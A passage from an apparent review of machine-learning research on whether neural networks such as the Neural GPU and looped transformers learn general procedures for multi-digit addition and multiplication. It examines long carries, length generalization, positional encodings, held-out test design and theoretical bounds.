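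Random training data have the same gap. Suppose we generate 10,000 decimal sums of each length up to 20 digits, as many as Kaiser and Sutskever used in binary. On average, they will contain about five carries that pass through five or more propagating columns, but only one training set in two or three will contain a carry through six or more. Ten times as much data would lengthen the longest carry by only about one column. A network that never carries through more than five columns can fit nearly all the training problems, so training puts very little pressure on it to learn the general rule.

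To see how much depended on chance, Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network with 1,121 different seeds. For each one, they measured the length of carry at which it started to get more than half of the sums wrong:

- 94% of the networks reached this point at 7 to 9 digits;
- 5.5% lasted to at least 33 digits;
- 1% lasted to at least 52 digits;
- the best network lasted to 112 digits.

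Almost no networks fell between 9 and 33, which suggests that training found two different kinds of solution. The networks in the larger group failed in roughly the same place as a window-limited adder with a window of seven to nine columns. Those in the smaller group could pass a carry further than 20 digits, the length of the longest numbers in their training data. They had learned something more general about carrying, but even the best of them did not carry reliably over every distance.

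The larger group's errors fit a limited window, or a signal that fades as it travels, much better than a correct procedure with occasional random slips. If a carry had the same chance of being lost at every column, and half of all carries were lost after eight columns, that chance would be about 8% per column. A random 100-digit sum contains about five propagating columns that receive a carry, so the networks would get only about 65% of such sums right. They actually got over 99% right, so the risk of losing a carry must have been very low at first and then risen with distance.

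Training more networks and keeping the best is not a practical solution. Price and colleagues roughly estimated that it would take 200 million attempts to find a network that could carry across 1,000 digits. Extrapolating from their figures for 33 and 52 digits gives a few million, which is still far too many. Identifying the best network would also require a test with long carries, since an ordinary random test could not distinguish the best of the 1,121 networks from one that drops carries after eight columns.

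Another remedy is to add sums with long carries to the training data. Price and colleagues tried this with 20-digit numbers, in which a carry can travel at most 20 columns. The network then usually got 20-column carries right but still failed on 30-column carries. Someone who tested it only on carries of up to 20 columns would have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed.

Papazov and colleagues later tested their own networks on numbers made of one repeated digit. They report that the Neural GPU handles at most 20 bits for addition and 8 for multiplication on such numbers, compared with 2,000 bits on random ones.

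### Leading zeros and averaging

The multiplication networks had the same trouble with carries. One got more than 99% of random 100-digit products right but failed much more often on pairs of numbers whose product is 10^100 or 10^100 − 1.

They also failed on some very easy problems. One network correctly multiplied 2 by 2, but when Price and colleagues put 99 zeros in front of each 2, it produced a block of stray digits in the middle of the answer. This network got 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits wrong when they had leading zeros. Such numbers are *out-of-distribution inputs*, meaning that the training data contained few or no examples like them. Leading zeros don't change the product, so any correct procedure for numbers of this length would ignore them.

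Networks trained with different seeds failed on different pairs of digits. Price and colleagues conclude that averaging the outputs of several networks removes these errors, because most of the networks will handle any given pair correctly. Averaging does not remove the carry errors, because all the networks fail on long carries.

This suggests that the two kinds of error have different causes. The leading-zero errors seem to depend on chance differences between training runs. Nothing in the training data determined what a network should do with 99 zeros, and each network did something slightly different. The carry errors appear in nearly every run, so they probably come from something the runs share, such as the scarcity of long carries in the training data. The network's design may also contribute by making short carries easier to learn than long ones, although it allows both.

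However, each network in an average still follows its own faulty procedure, and the average is right only because the faults do not coincide. Kaiser and Sutskever reported that averages of five networks almost always worked perfectly on long binary problems. In decimal addition, if only 5.5% of networks can carry over 33 digits or more, a random group of five will contain at least three of them about once in 650 tries. In the other groups, most of the networks drop the carry.

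### Decimal digits written in bits

Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, found another way to get a Neural GPU to learn decimal multiplication. They wrote each decimal digit as four bits and marked where each digit began. They trained five networks on products of two 5-digit numbers, and two of the five had an error rate below 1% on products of two 50-digit numbers.

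Freivalds and Liepins changed the network instead of using a curriculum. They trained it on all lengths at once and kept a single set of weights throughout. They let it copy information directly to neighbouring cells, and they replaced the smooth curves that limit each cell's values with straight lines that have sharp cut-offs. Networks with the smooth curves also fitted the training data easily, but did badly on longer numbers.

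Like Price and colleagues, they used binary to help the network learn decimal multiplication. They wrote the decimal digits in bits, so the network no longer had to learn the meaning of ten arbitrary symbols, which may have been a large part of the difficulty. It still had to carry at ten, so the task was not the same as binary multiplication. Price and colleagues also found that placing one number directly under the other made addition easier to learn but multiplication harder.

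The figure of less than 1% doesn't show how many answers were completely right, because Freivalds and Liepins measured accuracy as the share of correct output bits. The product of two 50-digit numbers has up to 100 digits, or 400 bits. If 1% of the bits are wrong and the errors are scattered at random, only about 2% of the answers will be completely right, but most could be right if the errors are concentrated in a few answers.

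For binary multiplication, they also counted how many whole answers were wrong. At 2,000 bits, their best network got 19 of 1,024 products wrong. Most of the five networks also made a few mistakes on short numbers, sometimes even on training problems. These errors cannot be due to length alone. Freivalds and Liepins accept that a network that has truly learned an algorithm should make no errors at any length, and write that theirs had not yet achieved this.

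Some later networks of the same family make rare errors. *NCPU* (2026) tested small adders, which also consist of a grid of cells with a learned local rule, on every possible pair of numbers. Eleven of 13 four-bit adders were right on all 256 pairs, and the other two failed on one pair each. Two eight-bit adders failed on 7 and 6 of the 65,536 pairs. A test of 10,000 random pairs would have missed all six of the second adder's errors about 40% of the time.

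The answers in these adders also decayed over time. Training had used between 64 and 128 steps, and when the researchers ran four of the adders for longer, three had lost most of their correct answers by step 256. Such drift is a particular risk for networks that take more steps on longer inputs, because an error too small to matter after 40 steps may grow large enough to change the answer by step 4,000.

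Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, avoids the drift by rounding every cell to a whole number after each step. The network has only 321 weights. It trained on binary numbers of 2 to 6 bits and made no errors in tests of up to 4,096 bits, and all ten seeds succeeded. But it had much more help than the Neural GPU, which had to find a procedure from problems and answers alone. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of bits in a grid beforehand and trained the network on single steps of long multiplication, with the correct next state as the answer.

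Wei tested 50 random pairs at each length above 16 bits. Finding no errors in 50 pairs puts an upper limit of about 6% on the error rate at that length, which is weak evidence for so strong a result. A better test is possible because the network computes each cell from a block of nine. In a correct multiplication, each position in a block holds either a number from 0 to 3 or the marker for the edge of the grid, so there are at most 5^9 possible blocks (about two million). Checking the network on all of them could show that every step is right for numbers of any length.

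### What a curriculum changes

Base-by-base training enabled the Neural GPU to succeed at decimal multiplication, where a network of the same size had failed without it. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) reports a similar result for transformers, which learned to continue sequences governed by several rules when training introduced the rules one at a time, in cases where training on all of them together had failed.

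Not every curriculum has this effect. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. Each learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements into larger and larger blocks, much as Ladner and Fischer's method of addition does with columns. Others first determined whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, then worked out the rest in blocks. The first method generally worked better on longer sequences.

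Li and colleagues could push transformers towards the second method by first training them to predict only whether the number of swaps was even or odd. That method generalized less well, although the easier task had seemed like sensible preparation. A curriculum of increasing lengths had no obvious effect. Of five transformers trained this way, two learned the first method and three the second, about the same split as without the curriculum.

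A curriculum can also extend a network's range without making it general. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), networks that could add numbers of 3 to 7 digits then trained on their own answers to longer sums. With the paper's compositional method, they reached 23 digits after eight rounds that added two digits each, which is as far as the curriculum went. When the networks answered the longer sums directly, they gained at most one digit, because most of their answers were wrong from ten digits on. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained a small transformer in four stages on numbers of up to three digits. The transformer learned to add and subtract them well but got every problem with four-digit numbers wrong.

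A curriculum is therefore a reason to expect a different, perhaps better, network, but the same test result is equally strong evidence about what a network has learned whether or not it was trained with a curriculum.

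## Testing transformers on longer numbers than they were trained on

An algorithm learned from numbers of up to 20 digits would also work on 40-digit numbers, whereas many heuristics would not. Researchers therefore often treat *length generalization*, meaning correct answers on numbers longer than any in training, as evidence that a transformer has learned an algorithm. However, a transformer that can carry correctly may still fail on longer numbers because it combines digits from different columns. It may also succeed with a heuristic that handles only short runs of consecutive carries, because longer random sums rarely contain much longer runs.

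### Designing a length test

Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 10, 20 or 40 digits, then tested them on every combination of lengths for the two numbers, well beyond the training range. Their main measure is the greatest length up to which the average exact-match score stays above 99%. The average for 72 digits, for example, covers all 143 combinations in which the longer number has 72 digits. Both numbers have 72 digits in only one of these combinations, so a network could fail on every sum of two 72-digit numbers and still average 99.3%.

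*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on binary numbers of fewer than 20 bits and tested at nine lengths from 20 to 60 bits. Kuo and colleagues report average accuracy over the nine lengths. Because that average hides where the decline begins, they also report the greatest length at which the networks averaged at least 90% accuracy. For addition, they trained 32 networks with different seeds, enough to measure how much the result depends on chance. Ibrahimli and colleagues used three seeds for each training range, but their length figures come from one network per range.

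Every test also has a limit on problem size. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) stopped at expressions with 30 levels of brackets because they ran out of computer memory. Their networks had made no errors up to that point, so the test could not show where, or whether, the networks would fail. Networks that repeat a calculation also need a limit on the number of repetitions. Ibrahimli and colleagues raised this limit for their 40-digit network from 55 in training to 200 in testing, because a correct procedure would still fail if it ran out of steps.

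The digits tested matter as much as the lengths, because making random sums ten times longer adds only about one column to their longest carry. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this problem by testing each length twice, once with random binary numbers and once with a row of ones plus one. Its network is not a transformer and has only 99 weights. After training on 16-bit numbers, it made no errors on either kind of sum at longer lengths.

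### Unfamiliar positions and lost digits

A transformer uses *attention* to collect information from other tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. Attention alone does not account for the order of the tokens, so designers usually add a *positional encoding*, a code for each token's position. In an absolute encoding, every position has its own code. A sum of two 20-digit numbers, including the plus and equals signs and a 21-digit answer, takes up 63 tokens. If the network is trained on nothing longer, it has never used the code for position 64.

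Longer numbers also put matching digits farther apart. In a sum of two n-digit numbers, the two digits of a column are n + 1 tokens apart, so a network trained on numbers of up to 20 digits has never had to match digits more than 21 tokens apart.

Even if a transformer identifies the right digit, it may give that digit too little attention in a long sum. Attention weights add up to 1, so additional tokens leave less weight for the right digit. Suppose that digit gets 1,000 times the weight of each other token. It then receives 94% of the attention among 60 tokens, but only 63% among 600.

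Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept the input at 256 tokens so that they could test unfamiliar distances without introducing unfamiliar positions. They trained transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then changed the delay. Accuracy fell outside the trained range, least in networks without positional encoding and most in those with RoPE, which many large language models use. A transformer can therefore fail at unfamiliar distances even when the task requires no arithmetic.

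Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, found a similar effect in a task that does require step-by-step work. Their networks had to work out which of five people held which coloured ball after a series of swaps, and the rule for swapping was the same in every test. After training on 2 to 10 swaps, networks without a positional encoding and networks with an absolute encoding both got every problem of that length right. On 11 to 19 swaps, those without a positional encoding got 90.6% of answers completely right, while those with an absolute encoding got 18.0%. When the researchers wrote each swap as a short sentence instead of a single token, the networks with an absolute encoding scored 0.3%.

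Strictly speaking, a network that cannot pair up digits from the same column has not learned an algorithm for addition, because pairing them is part of the procedure. But this failure is not evidence that the network uses a heuristic for carrying.

### How much of the algorithm the aids supply

Researchers have found several ways to help transformers with longer numbers. Each one does some of the work of schoolbook addition for the network.

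Reversed digits supply the right-to-left order, and they also make carrying much easier. When the network writes the lowest digit first, it can work out each carry from the two digits of the previous column and the answer digit below them, so it never has to look back along a chain of carries. For example, if the digits of a column sum to 9 and the network has written 0 below them, a carry came in and another goes out to the next column, but if it has written 9, no carry came in and none goes out. Even 99...9 + 1 becomes a series of one-column steps. A network that gets this sum right with reversed digits has therefore shown less than one that has to write the highest digit first.

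**Index hints** are symbols added to the text to mark each digit's column. Digits in the same column get the same symbol, so the model can find them by matching symbols, which is easier than finding them at distances that didn't occur in training.

Abacus embeddings supply similar information through the positional encoding, which labels each digit with its position within its number. The network still has to learn that digits with the same label correspond.

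Position coupling goes a little further by giving the same position code to every digit in a column, including the answer digit, so the designer has done nearly all of the digit matching for the model.

None of these aids contains the sums of two digits or the rule for when to carry, so the network has to learn those from examples. Ibrahimli and colleagues compare the main results from 2023 and 2024, including these:

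| Study | Aids | Longest numbers in training | Result on longer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Reversed digits or written steps | 7 digits | Failure at 8 digits |
| Yongchao Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | Reversed digits, index hints, special positional encodings | 40 digits | Over 98% at 100 digits |
| McLeish and colleagues, 2024 | Abacus embeddings, often with repeated layers | 20 digits | 99% at 100 digits |
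| Cho and colleagues, 2024 | Reversed digits, position coupling, padding with zeros | 30 digits | Over 95% up to 200 digits |

The methods differ in too many ways to rank the aids from the table. The results suggest that matching digits was a large part of the difficulty, because networks did not get past the trained lengths with reversal alone, but reached several times those lengths when the columns were also marked.

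Zhou and colleagues' score comes from the best of ten networks. Accuracy on longer numbers depended heavily on the starting weights and the order of the training examples, even among networks that did well at the lengths they were trained on.

### Repeating a layer as often as the problem needs

An ordinary transformer passes every input through the same number of layers, however long the sum. A *looped transformer* applies one layer, or a small block of layers, repeatedly with the same weights, so it can take more steps on longer numbers, as the Neural GPU does. For binary addition, each step could add every column without carrying, then write the carries one place to the left as a new number to add. Starting from 0111 + 0001, this gives 0110 + 0010, then 0100 + 0100, then 0000 + 1000, then 1000. A longer carry only requires more repetitions of the same step.

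The network also needs a stopping rule. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Graves trained recurrent networks to learn how many steps to take. On numbers of up to five digits, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of digits, with about one step per digit in the most efficient networks. Fan, Du and colleagues applied variable steps to transformers in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), and found that running more loops on longer problems let the transformers solve problems longer than those they were trained on.

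#### Learned stopping without positional information

Ibrahimli and colleagues applied a single layer repeatedly, with no positional encoding or column labels. After each repetition, the network calculates a probability of stopping for each token. The training loss adds up the prediction error after every repetition, weighted by the probability of stopping there, plus a small penalty that favours short calculations. In testing, a token stops once its cumulative probability of stopping passes 0.2.

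The networks trained on up to 10, 20 and 40 digits stayed above 99% accuracy up to 13, 34 and 72 digits respectively, and their accuracy fell gradually beyond those lengths. They used more repetitions on longer answers. A network that always ran 40 repetitions learned the trained lengths but did much worse on longer numbers, although this compares one run with three.

The networks were about as accurate on sums with long carries as on other sums until the numbers approached the lengths at which the networks failed. This is evidence against the networks using only a short window of digits to work out carries. It is weaker evidence than it would be in ordinary notation, because Ibrahimli and colleagues reversed the digits, which makes carrying considerably easier, although it doesn't help with matching columns.

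They also examined the network's internal activity and found that the network settled the lower digits in earlier repetitions and the higher digits in later ones, as a column-by-column procedure would. They did not alter this activity to find out whether the answers depend on it.

#### Random stopping and the spread across seeds

Kuo and colleagues used a block of three layers and compared four ways of choosing the number of repetitions in training. They varied the number at random in one method, and in another the network learned a probability for each number. The table gives their results for binary addition, averaged over 20 to 60 bits:

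| Repetitions in training | Correct at the best number of repetitions | Correct with the method's own stopping rule | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| One per bit | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| One per bit, plus or minus up to 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Learned | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

The scores in the second column come from trying many different numbers of repetitions and using the right answer to choose among them. They show whether the network produced the correct sum at any point, which is useful for diagnosis but would not help someone who doesn't know the answer. The standard deviations are also for these scores.

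With learned stopping, the networks averaged at least 90% by this generous measure on numbers of up to 30 bits. That is well beyond the 19-bit maximum in training, but far short of a procedure that works for numbers of any length. Networks with a fixed number of repetitions varied greatly from seed to seed on longer numbers, even when they did equally well at trained lengths. Holding either the starting weights or the order of the examples constant did not remove this variation.

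Networks trained from different seeds can perform similarly without having learned a correct procedure. When Kuo and colleagues trained networks to copy a sequence, using learned stopping instead of one repetition per symbol reduced the standard deviation from 13.2 to 2.7 points, but it also lowered the average from 68.7% to 43.2%.

#### Perfect scores from tiny networks

Ito and colleagues trained much smaller looped transformers to evaluate expressions with brackets. One has 924 weights and does arithmetic modulo 10, keeping only the last digit of each result. Given ((2 + 3) * 4), it first replaces the innermost expression, (2 + 3), with 5, then replaces (5 * 4) with 0. It stops when no brackets remain.

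Ito and colleagues trained their networks on expressions with one or two levels of brackets, then tested them on 100 problems at each depth from 3 to 30. They found no errors, even though some problems were more than 18,000 tokens long. All ten seeds learned the arithmetic task, and nine of ten succeeded on each of two other tasks, logic and list operations. Standard looped transformers trained on the same arithmetic problems got only 10% to 23% right at depth 3, where guessing gets 10%.

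This success depends on how much of the procedure Ito and colleagues built into the network. Its positional encoding counts brackets to find the innermost expressions, its attention stays inside each of them, and sharp thresholds prevent small errors from building up. The network mainly has to learn which symbols open and close an expression, which tokens to combine, and a finite table of results. For logical expressions, Ito and colleagues also proved that a network with weights set by hand is correct at every depth. Trained networks do not always have the same attention weights as this one, so the proof does not automatically cover them.

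The arithmetic task contains no carries, because every intermediate result is a single digit. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not directly support long addition with carrying. Their perfect score is therefore good evidence that a small transformer can learn to repeat an exact step, but not that it can learn to add numbers of any length.

### Where looping breaks down

More repetitions do not guarantee success on longer problems. The accuracy of Jung and colleagues' small looped network fell from 90.6% on 11 to 19 swaps to 4.6% on 20 to 40 swaps. A larger one reached 35.1% on 20 to 40 swaps, but even the best networks' accuracy was close to chance on 40 to 80.

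In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained looped transformers to follow a chain of relations from one item to the next, with inputs of up to 12 tokens. One design keeps the current item in a fixed place and applies each relation to it in turn. When the researchers swapped in the internal state from another problem, the network applied its own next relation to the other problem's item, even beyond the trained length. The step it had learned was therefore general enough to work at new positions.

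The state that carried the current item deteriorated in longer problems. In inputs of 30 tokens, the network got 5.5% of the next steps right at positions 12 to 19. When Liang and colleagues replaced its state with the one from a matching input of 20 tokens, accuracy rose to 83.6%. They left the relations in the longer input unchanged, so the damaged state explained most of the failure.

The networks also rarely recovered from an error. If the chance of a first error at step k is h_k, the chance of completing K steps without one is

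(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × ... × (1 − h_K).

If h, the chance of an error at each step, is constant, accuracy declines gradually with length, as it would for a correct procedure with occasional slips. If h grows as the state deteriorates, accuracy falls more sharply, which can look as if a heuristic has reached its limit. A collapse at some length is therefore weak evidence for a heuristic unless the errors follow a pattern that the heuristic would produce.

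The same study shows how a network can pass a length test without working through all the steps. In one task, the network starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by the next number in the input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If it multiplies by 10 and later by 5, the result no longer depends on the starting number, because the product of 10 and 5 is 50. With random multipliers, the answer depends only on the last 20 in roughly nine cases out of ten. Liang and colleagues found networks that solved longer problems of this kind correctly, although the early intermediate results were hard to find inside the networks.

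When the divisor is a prime such as 19 or 29, the result always depends on the starting number, as long as every multiplier is nonzero. The networks failed to extend to longer problems with 19 or 29, although one design succeeded with 11. Adding random numbers resembles the easier task, because in most columns the digits being added determine the carry, regardless of the columns to their right.

### Predicting which tasks extend to longer inputs

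In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed that transformers can handle longer inputs than they were trained on if a short program in a language called RASP-L can solve the task. RASP-L's instructions correspond to operations a transformer can do on inputs of any length, such as finding earlier tokens that meet a condition. Ordinary transformers have trouble adding longer numbers unless they get index hints, which simplify the program needed. Fan and colleagues extended the idea to looped transformers and tasks that a program can solve by repeating such operations, such as addition.

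Huang, Yang and colleagues turned part of this conjecture into a theorem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). They used a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count the earlier tokens that meet a condition and compare the counts. Yang and colleagues give a short program that checks, for inputs of any length, whether brackets match and are nested at most four deep. At every position, it subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones and checks that the result is between 0 and 4. At the end, it checks that the two counts are equal.

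The theorem is about an idealized learner that receives longer and longer examples and chooses among the transformers that fit them. If a C-RASP program can solve the task, the learner eventually settles on a solution that works at every length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes this as a series of transformers converging on the same algorithm. Real training adjusts weights step by step on a limited sample, so we can use the theorem to predict what training may achieve, but it does not guarantee that result.

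Huang and colleagues prove that C-RASP cannot express the pattern Σ\*be\*, which means any symbols at all, then a b, then any number of e's. This limits how C-RASP programs can handle carrying. If b stands for a column that generates a carry, e for one that propagates a carry, and a third symbol for one that stops a carry, then the pattern describes exactly the sums in which a carry leaves the last column, reading from right to left. A C-RASP program therefore cannot determine this carry for chains of every length by reading the columns once. Writing the answer in reverse avoids the problem because the network records each carry's effect as it goes, and loops avoid it by passing the carry on in steps.

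Even when a suitable program exists, training may need too many examples. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, discuss recognizing strings with an even number of a's, up to a maximum of k. C-RASP can express this task for any k, but transformers fail to extend it to longer strings even for k = 50. The paper's upper limit on the number of examples needed grows exponentially with k for this task. The limit grows much more slowly for checking whether a string contains more than k a's, a task that transformers extend better.

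### How long the training examples must be

The theorem of Huang and colleagues guarantees success from some training length onwards but doesn't specify that length. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated such lengths for transformers with one or two layers. Their proof compares two transformers, f and g, that give nearly the same outputs on all inputs of up to N tokens. For any longer input x, they construct an input z of at most N tokens on which each transformer gives nearly the same output as it does on x. Since f and g nearly agree on z, they must also nearly agree on x. If f computes the correct function and g is the trained network, then g is nearly correct at every length.

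For one-layer transformers that round to p bits, the required N grows in proportion to the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L² Δ⁷ |Σ|⁶ τ² / ε².

Here γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one, L measures the size of the weights, and Δ is the number of positions after which the positional codes repeat. |Σ| is the number of different symbols, τ is the distance over which nearby tokens get special treatment, and ε is the allowed error. With 16 bits, the first quantity is 65,536 if the gap is 1 and over four billion if the gap is 0.5.

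These lengths are sufficient, but much shorter ones may be too. In experiments on tasks such as averaging every p-th symbol, Izzo and colleagues found that the error levelled off as the test inputs got longer. Longer training inputs lowered that final error, as the theory predicts. Yang and colleagues cite a similar observation from 2021. Models trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit numbers, whether they had 50 million weights or 3 billion, but training on 30-digit numbers could be enough for success on 60-digit ones.

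### From a finite test to a guarantee

To certify a trained network with a theorem of this kind, we don't need to know how training found its weights. We need four things:

- the theorem must cover transformers that can add numbers of every length;
- it must cover the network in question, including its positional encoding and the way it rounds numbers;
- we must be able to calculate the test length N, and it must be short enough to use;
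- the network must be right on every input up to N, or close enough that the correct digit always comes out on top.

No theorem discussed here meets all of these conditions for addition. The transformers that Henry and colleagues study cannot add numbers of every length, and no algorithm can calculate N for the more capable transformers that Yang and colleagues' theorem covers. Izzo and colleagues' bound for one-layer transformers can exceed any length that is practical to test. Even at 50 digits, there are about 10^100 pairs of numbers to check.

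Henry and colleagues also prove a version that needs only random samples. If K is large enough and the network is wrong on at most a fraction ε of random inputs up to length K, it is wrong on less than a fraction 3ε at any greater length. They find that using longer samples can help far more than adding samples. For example, suppose the alphabet has 12 symbols and inputs of 100 symbols are just long enough to reveal every difference between two transformers. By their formula, the test would need 12^100 times the basic number of samples at that length, but only about twice the basic number at 1,200 symbols.

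Guaranteeing a low error rate on random sums of every length would rule out every window-limited adder, meaning one that computes each digit from a fixed number of nearby columns. An adder with a six-column window rarely fails on random 100-digit sums, but it gets about 36% of random million-digit sums wrong because they have many more places where a long carry can occur. A low error rate at every length is therefore much stronger evidence against such an adder than a low error rate at 100 digits.

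## Withholding patterns and rewriting the problem

A network can fail on longer numbers because it carries incorrectly or because the digit positions are unfamiliar. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the numbers short. They either withhold a pattern from training and then test the network on it, or put a familiar problem in a different form.

### What a random split leaves out

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) shows that a random held-out test may be easy to pass. The problems are the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. As a baseline, Shintani used a simple program that collects digit rules from the training sums, such as "4 + 7 in the tens column, with a carry coming in, gives 2 and a carry". It combines these rules to answer new sums, and fails when a sum needs a rule that did not appear in training.

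| Sums withheld from training | Correct | Correct if the program also knows that a + b = b + a |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Sums with certain pairs of ones digits | 0% | 85.0% |
| Sums with certain tens digits and carries | 0% | 70.1% |
| Sums with a sustained carry | 0% | 0% |
| One of the two orders of each sum | 9.1% | 100% |

A random split almost never removes every example of a digit rule from the training data. Each rule for the tens column occurs in at least 45 sums, and the chance that a randomly held-out fifth of the data contains all of them is less than one in 10^31.

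The program scores 9.1% in the last row because it keeps separate rules for the ones and the tens. When it trains only on sums whose first number is no larger than the second, it can answer just 450 of the other 4,950 sums, the ones whose tens digits are equal. It would answer more if it used the same rules in both columns.

With a complete set of rules, this program would do schoolbook addition. It scores 0% on sustained carries because every test sum needs a rule missing from training, so the score doesn't show that it cannot carry. A network running a correct procedure with gaps in its table of digit sums would fail in the same way. A more informative split would keep every digit rule in training and withhold only a combination of them. With three-digit numbers, for example, we could withhold all sums in which a carry passes through both the tens and the hundreds, but keep sums in which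 it passes through only one.

### Four failures in a small transformer

Shintani then trained small transformers on all 10,000 sums, written in the form 49+07=056. One-layer networks got 92.0% of them right on average across five seeds. When Shintani added another leading zero to each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. The added zeros move the plus sign from the third place to the fourth and shift most of the digits. Leading zeros had also caused errors in the Neural GPU in 2016, but only for some pairs of digits.

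Two other ways of encoding positions helped the network predict single characters in the new layout, but exact match stayed at zero. Training on both layouts raised exact match to 44.3% on the new layout but lowered it from 92.0% to 58.9% on the original. The network was very small, and even the 92.0% was for sums in its training data. Its failure on the new layout is good evidence that it relied on fixed positions, but we can't infer much from it about how the network handled carries.

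A network trained on both layouts still got nearly every sum of two numbers from 100 to 999 wrong. In its training data, the numbers being added were never larger than 99, so the hundreds digit of the answer was 1 if the tens column produced a carry and 0 otherwise. The network had learned to set that digit from the carry alone. For 241 + 320, this rule gives a hundreds digit of 0 instead of 5. The rule is right for all 10,000 training sums, so no test on numbers below 100 could have exposed it.

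Shintani added training examples that contradicted the rule, and the network began to favour the correct digit. Adding the same amount of familiar data did not have this effect. With the contradicting examples, the network got the top two digits right on 69% of sums with no carry into the hundreds, up from almost none, but it got the whole answer right on only 3.3% of them.

The network still often combined correct upper digits with wrong lower ones. Further training on the upper digits alone hardly helped. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones worked best, raising exact match on the same kind of sum to 54.1%, compared with 31.0% for a control. In a two-layer network, most of the wrong answers with the top two digits right were wrong only in the tens digit. That digit was usually too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did.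 Adding examples aimed at these errors raised accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands from 66.4% to 82.2%.

Shintani argues that gaps in the digit rules alone cannot explain these failures, because the two-digit sums already contain all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry. That is true for a learner that applies the same rules in every column. But a learner with separate rules for each column, like Shintani's own baseline program, would have learned nothing from those sums about adding digits in the hundreds column. The failures are therefore good evidence that the network had not learned a single rule it could reuse across columns. The order of the stages is less certain, because each stage appeared only after a particular change to the training data.

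### Removing a neighbourhood of sums

A network might also answer a new sum by adjusting the answers to similar ones. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* by removing neighbouring sums from training. They trained the 2019 language model GPT-2 to add two numbers from 0 to 99. When the withheld sums were chosen at random, the model got them all right. They then withheld the 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, which form a square on a grid of all the number pairs. The model could answer sums near the edge of the square but failed towards the middle. When they withheld a smaller square, with both numbers from 45 to 55, it got every sum right. Hu and colleagues conclude that transformers rely on similar cases rather than rules.

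However, the larger square removes digit rules as well as neighbours. It contains every sum whose tens digits are 4 + 4, 4 + 5, 5 + 4 or 5 + 5, and these make up 400 of its 441 sums. The smaller square removes no rule entirely. For example, 44 + 46 stays in the training data as an example of 4 + 4 with an incoming carry. A network that added column by column, with a separate table for each column, would therefore also fail on the larger square and pass on the smaller one. But it would not do well near the edges of the larger square, so the good results there do support the explanation by similar cases.

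Missing rules explain the errors better when the model writes out each column step before answering. GPT-2 trained this way got sums such as 42 + 43 right but failed on sums such as 47 + 48. The tens column of 42 + 43 needs 4 + 4 = 8, which the model could learn from the ones column. The tens column of 47 + 48 needs 4 + 4 + 1, which never appeared in training because the ones column never receives a carry.

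The same explanation fits an experiment with a larger model, Llama-2-7B, which Hu and colleagues trained from random starting weights on numbers written in base 9. They withheld sums in which both numbers were between 280 and 420 in decimal. The model usually failed when both numbers had 4 as the first of their three base-9 digits, the only pair of first digits withheld entirely. It correctly computed 400 + 388 = 788, which was also withheld, but gave 500 for 400 + 400. Hu and colleagues see this as reliance on similar cases, but a missing entry for 4 + 4 in the highest column is a simpler explanation.

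### Few carries and long carries

Other researchers withhold sums according to their carries. In *Masked Diffusion Training Induces Resampling-like Carry Representations in Addition*, Jeong and Park trained one-layer transformers on six-digit sums with few carries and tested them on sums with more than two. They compared ordinary *autoregressive* training, in which a network learns to predict each token from the ones before it, with *masked diffusion*, in which it learns to fill in tokens hidden at random. A masked diffusion model can produce the digits of an answer in any order.

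The masked diffusion models did better on the withheld sums, but resampling the training data removed most of their advantage. Jeong and Park attribute the difference to how clearly the networks represent carries internally. They found no sign that the two kinds of training had produced different algorithms.

The number of carries in a sum doesn't measure how far any carry travels. The sum 555555 + 555555 has six carries, but each column produces its own, so an adder that looks back only one column would get it right.

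In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) measured distance instead, keeping all numbers at 32 digits and varying the number of consecutive propagating columns. They were looking for a shortcut much like the window-limited adder. Their networks were small masked diffusion models that first filled in either the digit they were most confident about or the ones digit. *PUMA* and *PAPL* are training methods that give more weight to the choices a confident-first network would make.

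| Training | Ordinary sums, most confident digit first | 28 or more propagating columns, most confident digit first | 28 or more propagating columns, ones digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| PUMA | 99.9% | 90.8% | 100% |
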